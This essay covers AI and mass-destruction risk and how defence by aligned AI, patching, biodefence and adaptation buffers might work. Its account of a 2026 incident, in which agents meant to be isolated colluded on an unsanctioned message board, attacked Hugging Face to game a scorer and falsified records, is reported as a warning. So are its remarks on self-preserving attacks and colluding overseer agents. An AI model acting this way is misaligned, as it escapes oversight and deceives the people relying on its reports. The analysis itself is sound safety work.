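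AI could remove the protection that comes from needing helpers, who may ask what the work is for, regret it afterwards or confide in a relative. If a model can do the helpers' work, such as answering questions that would otherwise go to a chemist, someone who could never have recruited a team could act alone. This may matter more than any change in the number of willing people.

A model that refuses dangerous requests restores some of the protection that came from attackers needing human helpers, who might refuse. The model may even refuse more reliably than people would, because an attacker turned away by one copy cannot expect another copy to comply. But a trick that gets past one copy will probably work on all of them. Some developers may also have models report their users, which raises privacy problems. An attacker who has the weights can remove both safeguards and use the model without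 being refused or reported.

### AI systems as willing actors

Some of the willing actors may be machines. Torres counts superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, among the agents that could destroy the world. Even without hating anyone, it might destroy people because they were in the way of some unrelated goal. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that how much power such a system confers matters more than whether it has an operator or operates itself. A sect like Aum could do great damage with an obedient one.

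People can also deliberately give AI agents the goal of mass destruction. *The desire to end the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone set up in 2023 with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. The agent searched the web and posted threats but achieved nothing, because the model behind it was weak.

None of the social measures above, such as therapy or a political settlement, would work on a misaligned model, because it has no childhood, grievance or family. Thousands of copies of one model would also share the same fault, so they could all become willing to cause mass destruction at once. The nearest equivalent to preventing radicalisation is for developers to train models well and test them before release. But a single willing person could retrain a published model and run thousands of copies that are also willing.

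## Defence by widely deployed aligned AI

No social or technical measure is likely to reduce the number of willing attackers to zero, so defenders also need to make attacks fail. With better AI than the attackers have, they could repair software before anyone breaks into it, notice an outbreak early and stop a disease from spreading. A dangerous model on someone's laptop would then do limited harm, and nobody would have to watch the laptop. The proposal rests on four premises:

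1. Most of the capable AI in the world is aligned.
2. The people who direct aligned AI hold most of the world's resources, including computing power.
3. They can turn those resources into protection at a cost they can sustain.
4. The protection is in place before the attacks come.

If any premise is false, the defence can fail even if the others are true. Timing alone can make the fourth premise false, if defenders would have won with a few more years to prepare.

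### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain flexible long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. The idea is similar to strategy-stealing, a mathematical argument about board games in which an extra move never does any harm. In some of these games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too, and both players can't win.

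Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group could copy its strategy. They should then end up with about 99% of the influence, and they could do better by cooperating against the unaligned AI. This is the best argument for the second premise, because it explains why a majority of resources might be enough even if nobody can predict what the unaligned AI will do.

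Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for argument and listed eleven ways it could fail. The first is that alignment may be hard. If developers can't make aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI, people can't copy strategies that take more intelligence than their own AI has. Another is that an unaligned AI could threaten to kill everyone, and people might have no equally good threat in return, because software doesn't need air or food.

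The second exception is especially serious for mass destruction. If an attacker releases a pathogen, defenders gain nothing by releasing one of their own. Defenders could keep 99% of long-run influence and still lose billions of people, since the assumption concerns influence over the future, not survival. So even if Christiano's assumption is true, the third premise needs separate evidence that having more resources helps defenders protect people.

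In the comments, Christiano accepted as a further exception that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The researcher Wei Dai raised a deeper problem. An aligned AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them, and unaligned rivals can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that a user's wishes could be as broad as acquiring influence and keeping control of it, so the AI would not have to follow a poor plan step by step. This makes aligned AI more competitive, but also gives it more freedom to do harm if its alignment is slightly wrong.

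### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different route to the same goal in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. Inventors and funders would speed up technologies that make defence easier, rather than all technology. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and tools that help people judge what they read. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer, as evidence that people can live more freely where defence is easy, because they need no strong central protector.

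Many of Buterin's defences would work even if most AI were not aligned. An air filter, for example, removes a virus regardless of who released it or which model advised them. Christiano's argument depends on aligned AI that can match the attacker's AI.

The main difficulty is telling which technologies favour defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that look for flaws in software, since attackers can use the same tools to find a way in. Funders have to judge whether such a tool helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may change as the tool improves. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin suggested that, in addition to defence, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial-scale AI hardware would need regular authorisation to keep running, but personal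 computers would not.

### How the balance changes with investment

The third premise is about the offence-defence balance, or how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides spend more. The question applies directly to cheap AI, which gives both sides more ability for the same money.

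One of their models covers software flaws. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. If neither finds more than *N*, the expected number of zero days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

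| Flaws each side finds | Chance the defender missed a given flaw | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, and if both find all of them, the attacker has none left to use. Defenders who get better tools first can avoid the stage where the attacker's advantage is greatest. If they find eight of ten flaws while the attacker finds two, the expected number of zero days is only 0.4.

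Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a weak point defeats an attack there.
- Enough spending lets the defender fully cover every weak point.
- At lower spending there are gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point.

They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which a large enough army can hold the whole front. They also found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which may happen more often if both use similar AI tools.

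Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each missile, one missile in ten gets through on average. An attack with 10 missiles lands one, and an attack with 1,000 lands 100, even though the defender also spends a hundred times as much on interceptors. When defence works like this, making tools cheaper for both sides favours the attacker, however cheap they become.

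The software model also assumes that a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If owners fix only 80% of the flaws they find, and both sides find all ten, the attacker can still use two. More searching would not fix those two, so the speed of repair matters as much as the power of the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

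### Finding and patching flaws with AI

The best public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, teams had to build systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results. CyberScoop reported that seven of 90 teams reached the final.

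The systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA elsewhere says the teams found 86% and patched 68%, which would fit a total of 63 flaws. Those shares were up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier.

The competition's final round cost about $359,000 in total for computing and language-model fees, or about $152 per successful task. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked with DARPA on the competition, compares this with the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

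The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. This gap matters because much of the software in operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C. The competition shows that automatic repair can be cheap, but the systems faced no live attackers, and nobody had to install the patches while keeping a service such as a hospital running.

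In 2026 AI companies started giving defenders early access to strong models. OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in May, and The Hacker News (2026) compared it with Anthropic's use of its Mythos model to help defenders. Daybreak began with three versions of GPT-5.5. Anyone could use the ordinary version, verified defenders could use one with fewer restrictions, and the most permissive was for specialists authorised to test systems. According to SiliconANGLE, a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, helped OpenAI's engineers find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google patched.

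OpenAI's *Daybreak* announcement (June 2026) says its security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool had judged another 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI concludes that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them.

Its project for open-source software, Patch the Planet, illustrates the problem. The programme's website, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, lists these totals for 65 projects:

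| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings for people to check | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 661 |
| Patches accepted by the projects | 458 |

About a quarter of the findings had led to an accepted patch. Some of the rest may be false alarms or still waiting for review, so the unpatched share is not a failure rate. But an accepted patch protects users only once they install it. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and the June announcement cites research finding that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the new code. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the tools, and they do not show whether successful attacks became rarer.

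Attackers' tools got better over the same months. The same ability helps attackers and defenders. OpenAI reported that its specialist version of GPT-5.5 turned 39.5% of the known flaws in one test into working attacks, compared with about 26% for the ordinary version. AISI's tests showed how cheaply an attacker with an open model can try to break into a network, but not how often attempts would succeed against an organisation using Daybreak.

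### Who gets protected

A national average can hide the organisations that never improve their defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that lag in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only if companies spend money on defence. If a defender spends nothing, an attacker who makes any serious effort has an advantage. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals, water companies and power suppliers use the best tools, the other 500 are still open to attack, and AI makes them easy to find.

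OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, non-profit organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. In August it also widened a scheme that lets security firms build its models into products their customers already use (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This scheme may help small organisations more than the subsidy, because a hospital without a security team cannot do much with a stronger model but can accept an update.

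Restrictions on strong models can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to understand the attack, but OpenAI's misuse safeguards blocked them, and they switched to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Defense One (2026). A question about how an intrusion worked looks much the same whether an attacker or a victim asks it. Programmes like Daybreak try to solve this by verifying users beforehand, but a company that has not registered may need help within hours.

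The incident also complicates the case for keeping weights private. Published models can help attackers, but the model the defenders were able to use in July was a published one.

### Stopping an epidemic

Defence is harder in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biological attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a better model may not be enough, because a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker one. The defender's lead also disappears if both models come close to the best possible performance in a field, and the outcome then depends on whether that field favours attack.

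Defenders do not have to cure everybody to end an epidemic, though. They need each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average. If each case would infect *R* people when nobody has protection, and a measure cuts spread by a fraction *E* among those it covers, the share of people it must cover is

(1 − 1/*R*) / *E*

The original strain of COVID-19 had an *R* of roughly 3, and later strains spread considerably faster. A measure used alone would need this much coverage:

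| Cut in spread among people covered | Coverage needed if *R* is 3 | Coverage needed if *R* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 83% | Cannot stop it alone |
| 60% | Cannot stop it alone | Cannot stop it alone |

Detecting an outbreak early gives people more time to respond, though it stops no infections by itself. Laboratories can already sequence the genetic material in sewage, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also tests volunteers arriving at airports and waste water from aircraft. Most routine tests look for known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could reveal an unfamiliar one, but few places use it regularly. If cases double every three days, an alarm when one person in 100,000 has caught the disease comes about 20 days earlier than an alarm at one in 1,000. In a city of ten million, the earlier alarm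 would come at 100 infections instead of 10,000. A system that covered only rich cities would miss an outbreak that began elsewhere until travellers carried it in.

**Protective equipment.** A well-fitting N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles used to test it, and reusable rubber respirators can last for years. The difficulty is having enough respirators and getting people to wear them properly. In March 2020 the American emergency stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Even perfect respirators would not stop a disease with an *R* of 3 if people wore them for only half of their risky contacts. Equipping just the workers who run water, power, food supply and hospitals would take far fewer respirators. It would not end the epidemic, but it could keep society working until other measures did.

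**Air treatment.** Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first. Some hospitals have used ultraviolet light against tuberculosis for decades. Newer lamps use a wavelength called far-UVC that seems much safer for skin and eyes. In 2022 researchers reported that these lamps cut the amount of live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by more than 98%. Few buildings have them, and they may work less well in a crowded school than in a test chamber. They also do little to prevent infection between people standing very close together, or diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. To stop an epidemic on its own, air treatment would have to cover most places where people infect one another, including homes.

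**Fast vaccines.** Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Volunteers received it in March, and regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines of this type that December. Testing, manufacture and delivery therefore took almost all the time, and AI can speed up design much more easily than those steps. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. But a disease that doubles every three days could double 33 times in that period, in theory enough to spread from one person to everyone on Earth. Delivery of COVID-19 vaccines was also very uneven, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

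So vaccines have to come after measures that work against any germ, and the effects of those measures can be combined. Take a disease with an *R* of 6. Suppose air treatment blocks 80% of spread in places that account for half of all infections, respirators block 80% of spread in half of risky contacts, and isolating the sick prevents 30% of infections. Each case would then infect about 6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.5 others, and the epidemic would still grow. If a vaccine that was 80% effective also reached half the population, each case would infect about 0.9 others, and the epidemic would shrink. Extending the air treatment to places that account for 80% of infections would have the same effect without a vaccine.

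The calculation assumes that the gaps in one measure are unrelated to the gaps in another, but a town with no air treatment may also have few respirators and little vaccine, so the disease could keep spreading there. Vaccines also resemble interceptors in that each new pathogen may require its own. An attacker who released several at once could overwhelm vaccine factories, while clean air would work against every airborne pathogen. DNA screening would reduce the number of pathogens defenders have to face.

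### Why one success may be enough

An attacker can choose the place, time and method, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. This matters more if the harm spreads from where it starts. A cyberattack on one badly protected hospital is terrible for its patients, but it does not put other hospitals at risk unless they share the same software or network. To devastate civilisation, the attacker would have to succeed in many places before owners repaired the flaw, so defenders can tolerate some failures.

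Biological defence has to reach poor countries as well as rich ones, because vaccinating London does not help if an outbreak begins in a city without vaccines and spreads worldwide. It does not have to protect every individual, however. Some weapons could be even harder to defend against. Releasing a lot of energy in one place is easier than building something that can withstand it, and no amount of computing would enable a city to withstand a nuclear bomb.

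*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by Seth Herd, argues that the first premise is not enough. Herd assumes that developers learn to make human-level AI that reliably follows orders and can improve itself. He expects the first such systems to obey the people who run the projects, because those people like power and because obedience is easier to build than good values. As more groups get such a system, it becomes more likely that somebody vicious orders a first strike while everyone else hopes for peace.

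Herd later added that the first groups with such AI would probably take drastic action, even at great risk, to stop others from getting it. His argument shows why the word "legitimate" matters in the definition of aligned AI. An AI that obeys a terrorist is not aligned in that sense, but it is made to obey by the same technique as a defender's AI.

Lawful defenders are also bound by limits that attackers and their AI can ignore. An aligned AI that suspects someone of building a weapon cannot break into that person's computer or destroy their laboratory unless its principals have authority to order it. Defenders can still lawfully strengthen software and buildings beforehand, so these limits hinder them most when stopping an attack requires acting against the attacker.

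Contrary to Herd, defenders' greater resources may still help them a lot. States already have far more power than terrorists, and a small group building an industrial base for an attack would need time and might attract notice. This argument is much weaker for attacks that are cheap and quick to prepare.

Defenders' superior strength may not deter an unaligned AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an AI expecting its developer to shut it down or delete it might attack even with a low chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. A weak early attack might help defenders by revealing the danger before stronger systems existed, but relying on this is risky because one such attack might succeed.

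### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are the most direct test so far of whether companies can keep large numbers of capable agents aligned. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

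METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents did not seem to want to harm the company. Errors in the test had made some agents' tasks impossible to complete honestly, and those agents looked for another way to get a passing mark. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

An agent that breaks rules when it cannot succeed within them is especially worrying as a defender, because real security work often includes tasks that nobody can fully complete, such as keeping every intruder out of an old network. The agent might report a system as safe when it is not, or damage someone else's system to protect its own. METR also found deliberately falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though these were small-scale trials. If this became common, defenders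 could not rely on an agent's own account of its work.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Hundreds worked towards a shared aim, although they were not told to cooperate and the test was meant to keep them apart. If AI agents check one another, an overseer made from another copy of the same model might join the agents it oversees instead of reporting them.

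There are reasons not to conclude too much from one incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5%. The agents were also taking a test that rewarded breaking into systems. OpenAI said that the software and instructions surrounding a model in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold.

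Even if that figure is right, the number of agents matters. Suppose OpenAI had started 35,000 agents in July, so that the 700 attackers were 2% of them. A hundredfold drop would leave 0.02%, or 200 in every million. This is only an illustration, because ordinary users rarely set impossible hacking tasks. But a worldwide defence would use many millions of agents, some doing difficult security work with access to important systems.

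The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, the company could remove non-public information from the report, and other incidents were outside its scope. Greenblatt mentions that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

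### Defenders that become the threat

AI that protects important systems needs access to them, and an agent that can repair a power company's software could also disable it. The danger grows with the number of systems an agent can change and with how much it can do before a person checks. It also grows if everyone uses the same model. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use a different model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of acting against its owner. About ten will, and the other 990 can help contain the damage. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, there is a 1% chance that every defender fails at once.

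Using models from several developers would reduce that risk, though the models may share training data and methods, and therefore faults. Organisations can also let an agent propose a repair while separate software tests it and a person decides whether to install it. OpenAI says people control which changes its security tool applies. Such checks would probably have stopped many harmful actions in the July incident if they had covered everything the agents could reach, but the agents communicated through a shared service that nobody had designed for that purpose.

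Human approval also slows the defence. The systems in DARPA's competition needed about 45 minutes to write a patch, while a volunteer might take weeks to review one. If attackers start using a flaw within hours, owners will be tempted to let the AI install its own repairs. That would bring the third premise closer to true and make an error in the first more dangerous. Owners could allow automatic repairs only where mistakes are easy to undo, and keep people in charge of equipment such as power stations, where mistakes may be hard to undo.

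Agents that search for attackers on other people's machines would need even wider access, and would raise questions about surveillance as well as safety. Air filters, respirators and stored vaccines need no access to anyone's computer and cannot be misaligned, so defenders can use them to lower the risk from the threats they can stop without first knowing whether their AI is aligned.

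## The race between falling costs and new defences

Air filters, software repairs and spare respirators protect nobody until they are installed or delivered. Attackers have to wait too, because a new AI ability is expensive at first and they can't use it until they can afford it or someone gives it to them. Without universal monitoring, safety depends on having defences in place before attackers get that ability.

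### Why the largest investors meet a danger first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe the attackers' wait in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute. Better chips and algorithms increase the performance that a given sum buys, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the largest investors get better models for the same money and move ahead, while others reach their previous level.

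Their examples suggest how fast costs fall. Training a model to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. These are yearly factors of about 1.4 and 2.5, which together reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, which would raise the combined factor to about 8.5.

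Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that costs fall tenfold a year and that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train. The paper considers large investors, secondary companies and individuals. With illustrative budgets that stay constant, they would get the ability at these times:

| Actor | Training budget | Gets the ability | Cost of its year-4 model at year-0 prices |
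|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $1 billion | Year 0 | $10 trillion |
| Secondary company | $10 million | Year 2 | $100 billion |
| Individual | $100,000 | Year 4 | $1 billion |

The large investor sees the danger four years before the individual can cause it, and has a much better model by then. In practice, leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to about 20 times as much to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier. Larger budgets let the leader find the ability sooner but do not change when the individual can afford it. A leader willing to spend $10 billion would have found it a year sooner, leaving five years to prepare.

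The largest investors will not always be the first to develop a dangerous capability. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the compute that training GPT-3 did, so a specialised biological model could become dangerous without a giant training run. Developers can also miss an ability in their own model until the public is using it, which leaves less time to prepare.

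### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The preparations she lists include some that do not involve AI, such as teaching power companies about new threats and planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack.

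Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. Governments and companies can postpone its end through limited efforts to keep a capability from spreading, such as holding back open equivalents of the newest models. They can also start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities. Companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had begun. The laboratory trial with novices that summer found no clear benefit from AI on its core tasks. If her forecast was right but early, it gave defenders more time.

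A defence is ready in time if

time to build it ≤ forecast lead + delay before the ability spreads

The forecast lead is how long before the ability's first appearance defenders start work. The delay ends when attackers get the ability by the quickest route, whether that is theft, publication or training their own model. If a model first costs *C* to train, the attacker has *B* to spend and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, training their own takes ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r* years. For a model that first costs $1 billion, the delay is:

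| Yearly fall in cost | Attacker has $10 million | Attacker has $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

An attacker also needs data and skill, so these times may be too short. But many attackers could pool their money. If costs fall tenfold each year, having ten times as much money brings the date forward by only a year, so defenders do not need a precise estimate of the attacker's budget.

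Publishing the weights would end the buffer much sooner, after the current lag of three to nine months. If a thief posted them online the day training finished, defenders would have only the forecast lead.

### Which defences fit inside the buffer

Anthropic's Mythos is an example of how a short buffer can work for software. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave some companies private access, and defenders including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to find and repair flaws in their own products. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that these defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead.

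Those were skilled defenders working on their own code. Elsewhere repair is still the bottleneck, and both Lawfare and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* conclude that AI has sped up repair much less than the search for flaws. Older cases show how long the last owners can take to install a fix. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupt English hospitals. After a serious flaw was found in the logging program Log4j in 2021, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

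Biological defences take longer. Even the COVID-19 vaccines needed most of a year for testing and manufacture, and they reached poor countries much later. Nobody can design such a vaccine before knowing which pathogen to expect. But during a buffer, defenders can build factories and trial networks, and research vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner suggests this kind of investment.

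Screening rules are also slow to introduce. The American policy on synthetic DNA needs nearly a year to come fully into force, and the European Union needs more than a year just to adopt its Biotech Act. The best guide to how quickly buildings could be fitted with lamps or filters may be energy renovation, which the European Commission has said reaches only about 1% of the EU's building stock a year. Fitting a lamp or filter is a smaller job, but no government has yet required the owners of ordinary buildings to do it.

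The table compares these times with a buffer that ends when someone publishes the weights, and with the four years an attacker with $100,000 would need if costs fell tenfold each year.

| Defence | Likely time | Ready in 3–9 months? | Ready in 4 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches by well-staffed software companies | Weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Patches on old or neglected systems | Months to a decade | Partly | Mostly |
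| A new vaccine for rich countries | About a year | No, unless the 100-day goal succeeds | Yes |
| A new vaccine for poor countries | Over two years | No | Probably |
| A binding screening law | One to three years | No | Yes, in countries that pass it |
| Clean air in most buildings | Decades at the usual pace | No | Only in priority buildings |

Only the quickest repairs clearly fit inside the shorter buffer. If a screening law takes two years to prepare and weights spread after six months, legislators would have to start 18 months before the frontier model existed. Forecasting a specific threat that early is hard. Governments can start on clean air and spare respirators without a forecast, because these would also help against natural outbreaks.

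Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that an unprepared government may be left with only two options, a crackdown or acceptance. Within a few weeks of June 2026, the White House set up voluntary testing before release, banned access to Mythos worldwide, blocked public release of OpenAI's newest model and then lifted both restrictions. If officials react so unpredictably, a company that discovers a dangerous biological ability may hesitate to report it. Defenders would then lose the early warning that the buffer depends on.

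Holding a model back also delays its benefits, according to Lawfare. Those benefits might include medical research that would strengthen biological defences. The delay is therefore most useful when defenders have a list of jobs to finish during it, and does little good if nobody is doing them.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Preparing for one threat can involve many organisations, and some plans cover only blocking the attack itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the later ones.

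Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by restricting the materials it needs or threatening punishment. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. Remedy reduces the damage when an attack succeeds.

One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is a regional power grid. Governments could prevent some attacks by agreeing to pursue cyberterrorists across borders and by watching the grid's networks for intruders. The grid company could defend itself by using AI to repair flaws and by sharing warnings with other operators. Hospitals could keep backup generators, engineers could rehearse restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme could help people who lost income.

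The benefits of avoidance, defence and faster recovery multiply. Suppose the grid would otherwise face 100 serious attempts over a decade. If avoidance prevents half of them and defence stops 80% of the rest, ten succeed. If faster recovery then cuts the damage from each by 70%, the total harm equals that of three unprotected attacks. Together the measures remove 97% of the harm, though none would remove more than 80% alone. The result would be worse if one weakness, such as an exhausted engineering team, undermined all three.

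Backup generators and restart drills also work no matter which flaw the attackers use. But some remedies take years to prepare. Utilities have recently waited two years or more for large transformers, so a spare ordered on the day a dangerous model appeared would arrive after open-weight models had caught up.

Adaptation has to continue as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle:

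1. Identify and assess the risks from new AI systems.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure how well they work.

Tests of an unreleased model might show that it can break into the power grid's control systems. Engineers would then compare faster patching, isolating the control computers and buying spare equipment. After making the changes, they would run a simulated attack and use the results to start the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep doing this well.

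They say it may fail because people outside a specialist group may not understand the danger, the responsible bodies may lack money or skill, and countries may not coordinate. Britain took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. AI could require several such responses in that time, and a slow response does not help when the damage is irreversible.

### The case for resilience

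Kapoor and Narayanan make the broadest argument for relying on adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster, and only the rest of the fraudster's plan makes the email dangerous. Training the model to refuse therefore either blocks honest users or fails to stop dishonest ones. They consider defences later in the attack more reliable, such as spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff who know what to look for. For biological weapons, they place the defence at the point where someone buys materials.

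They also argue that controlling who has capable AI creates single points of failure. If most organisations depend on a few permitted models, one flaw affects all of them, just as computer worms spread easily when most computers ran the same version of Windows. Many separate defences would probably fail more gradually.

The two writers know that others expect far more dangerous AI than they do, so they favour policies that help either way, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for software. Publishing more models doesn't meet that condition, because they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, even though they think open models strengthen resilience by giving defenders access and preventing a few companies from gaining too much power. Publishing models also shortens the buffer, leaving defenders less time to prepare.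 Open models therefore increase safety only if defenders gain more from access to the weights than they lose from having less time.

Experience with software partly supports their optimism. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale beyond human ability. Anybody could download those tools, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. The earlier spread of the internet was more disruptive, and for a time 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

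The argument is weaker for biology. Kapoor and Narayanan say that whatever protects against existing bioterrorism will also protect against the AI-assisted kind. The same types of measures probably will work, but more protection will probably be needed, because if AI leads to more competent attempts, more will get past the same defence. Society recovered from the early computer worms because each did limited damage, but it could not rely on learning from a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions.

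Resilience is also hard to deliver. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the slowness of American government, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. A country can therefore announce a resilience policy and still have little idea whether its hospitals or water companies would withstand an attack.

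### Developing defences before dangers

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Buterin's defensive acceleration draws on the second part, speeding up protective technologies. A grant that cuts the time to build a defence from three years to one helps as much as delaying the spread of the danger by two years.

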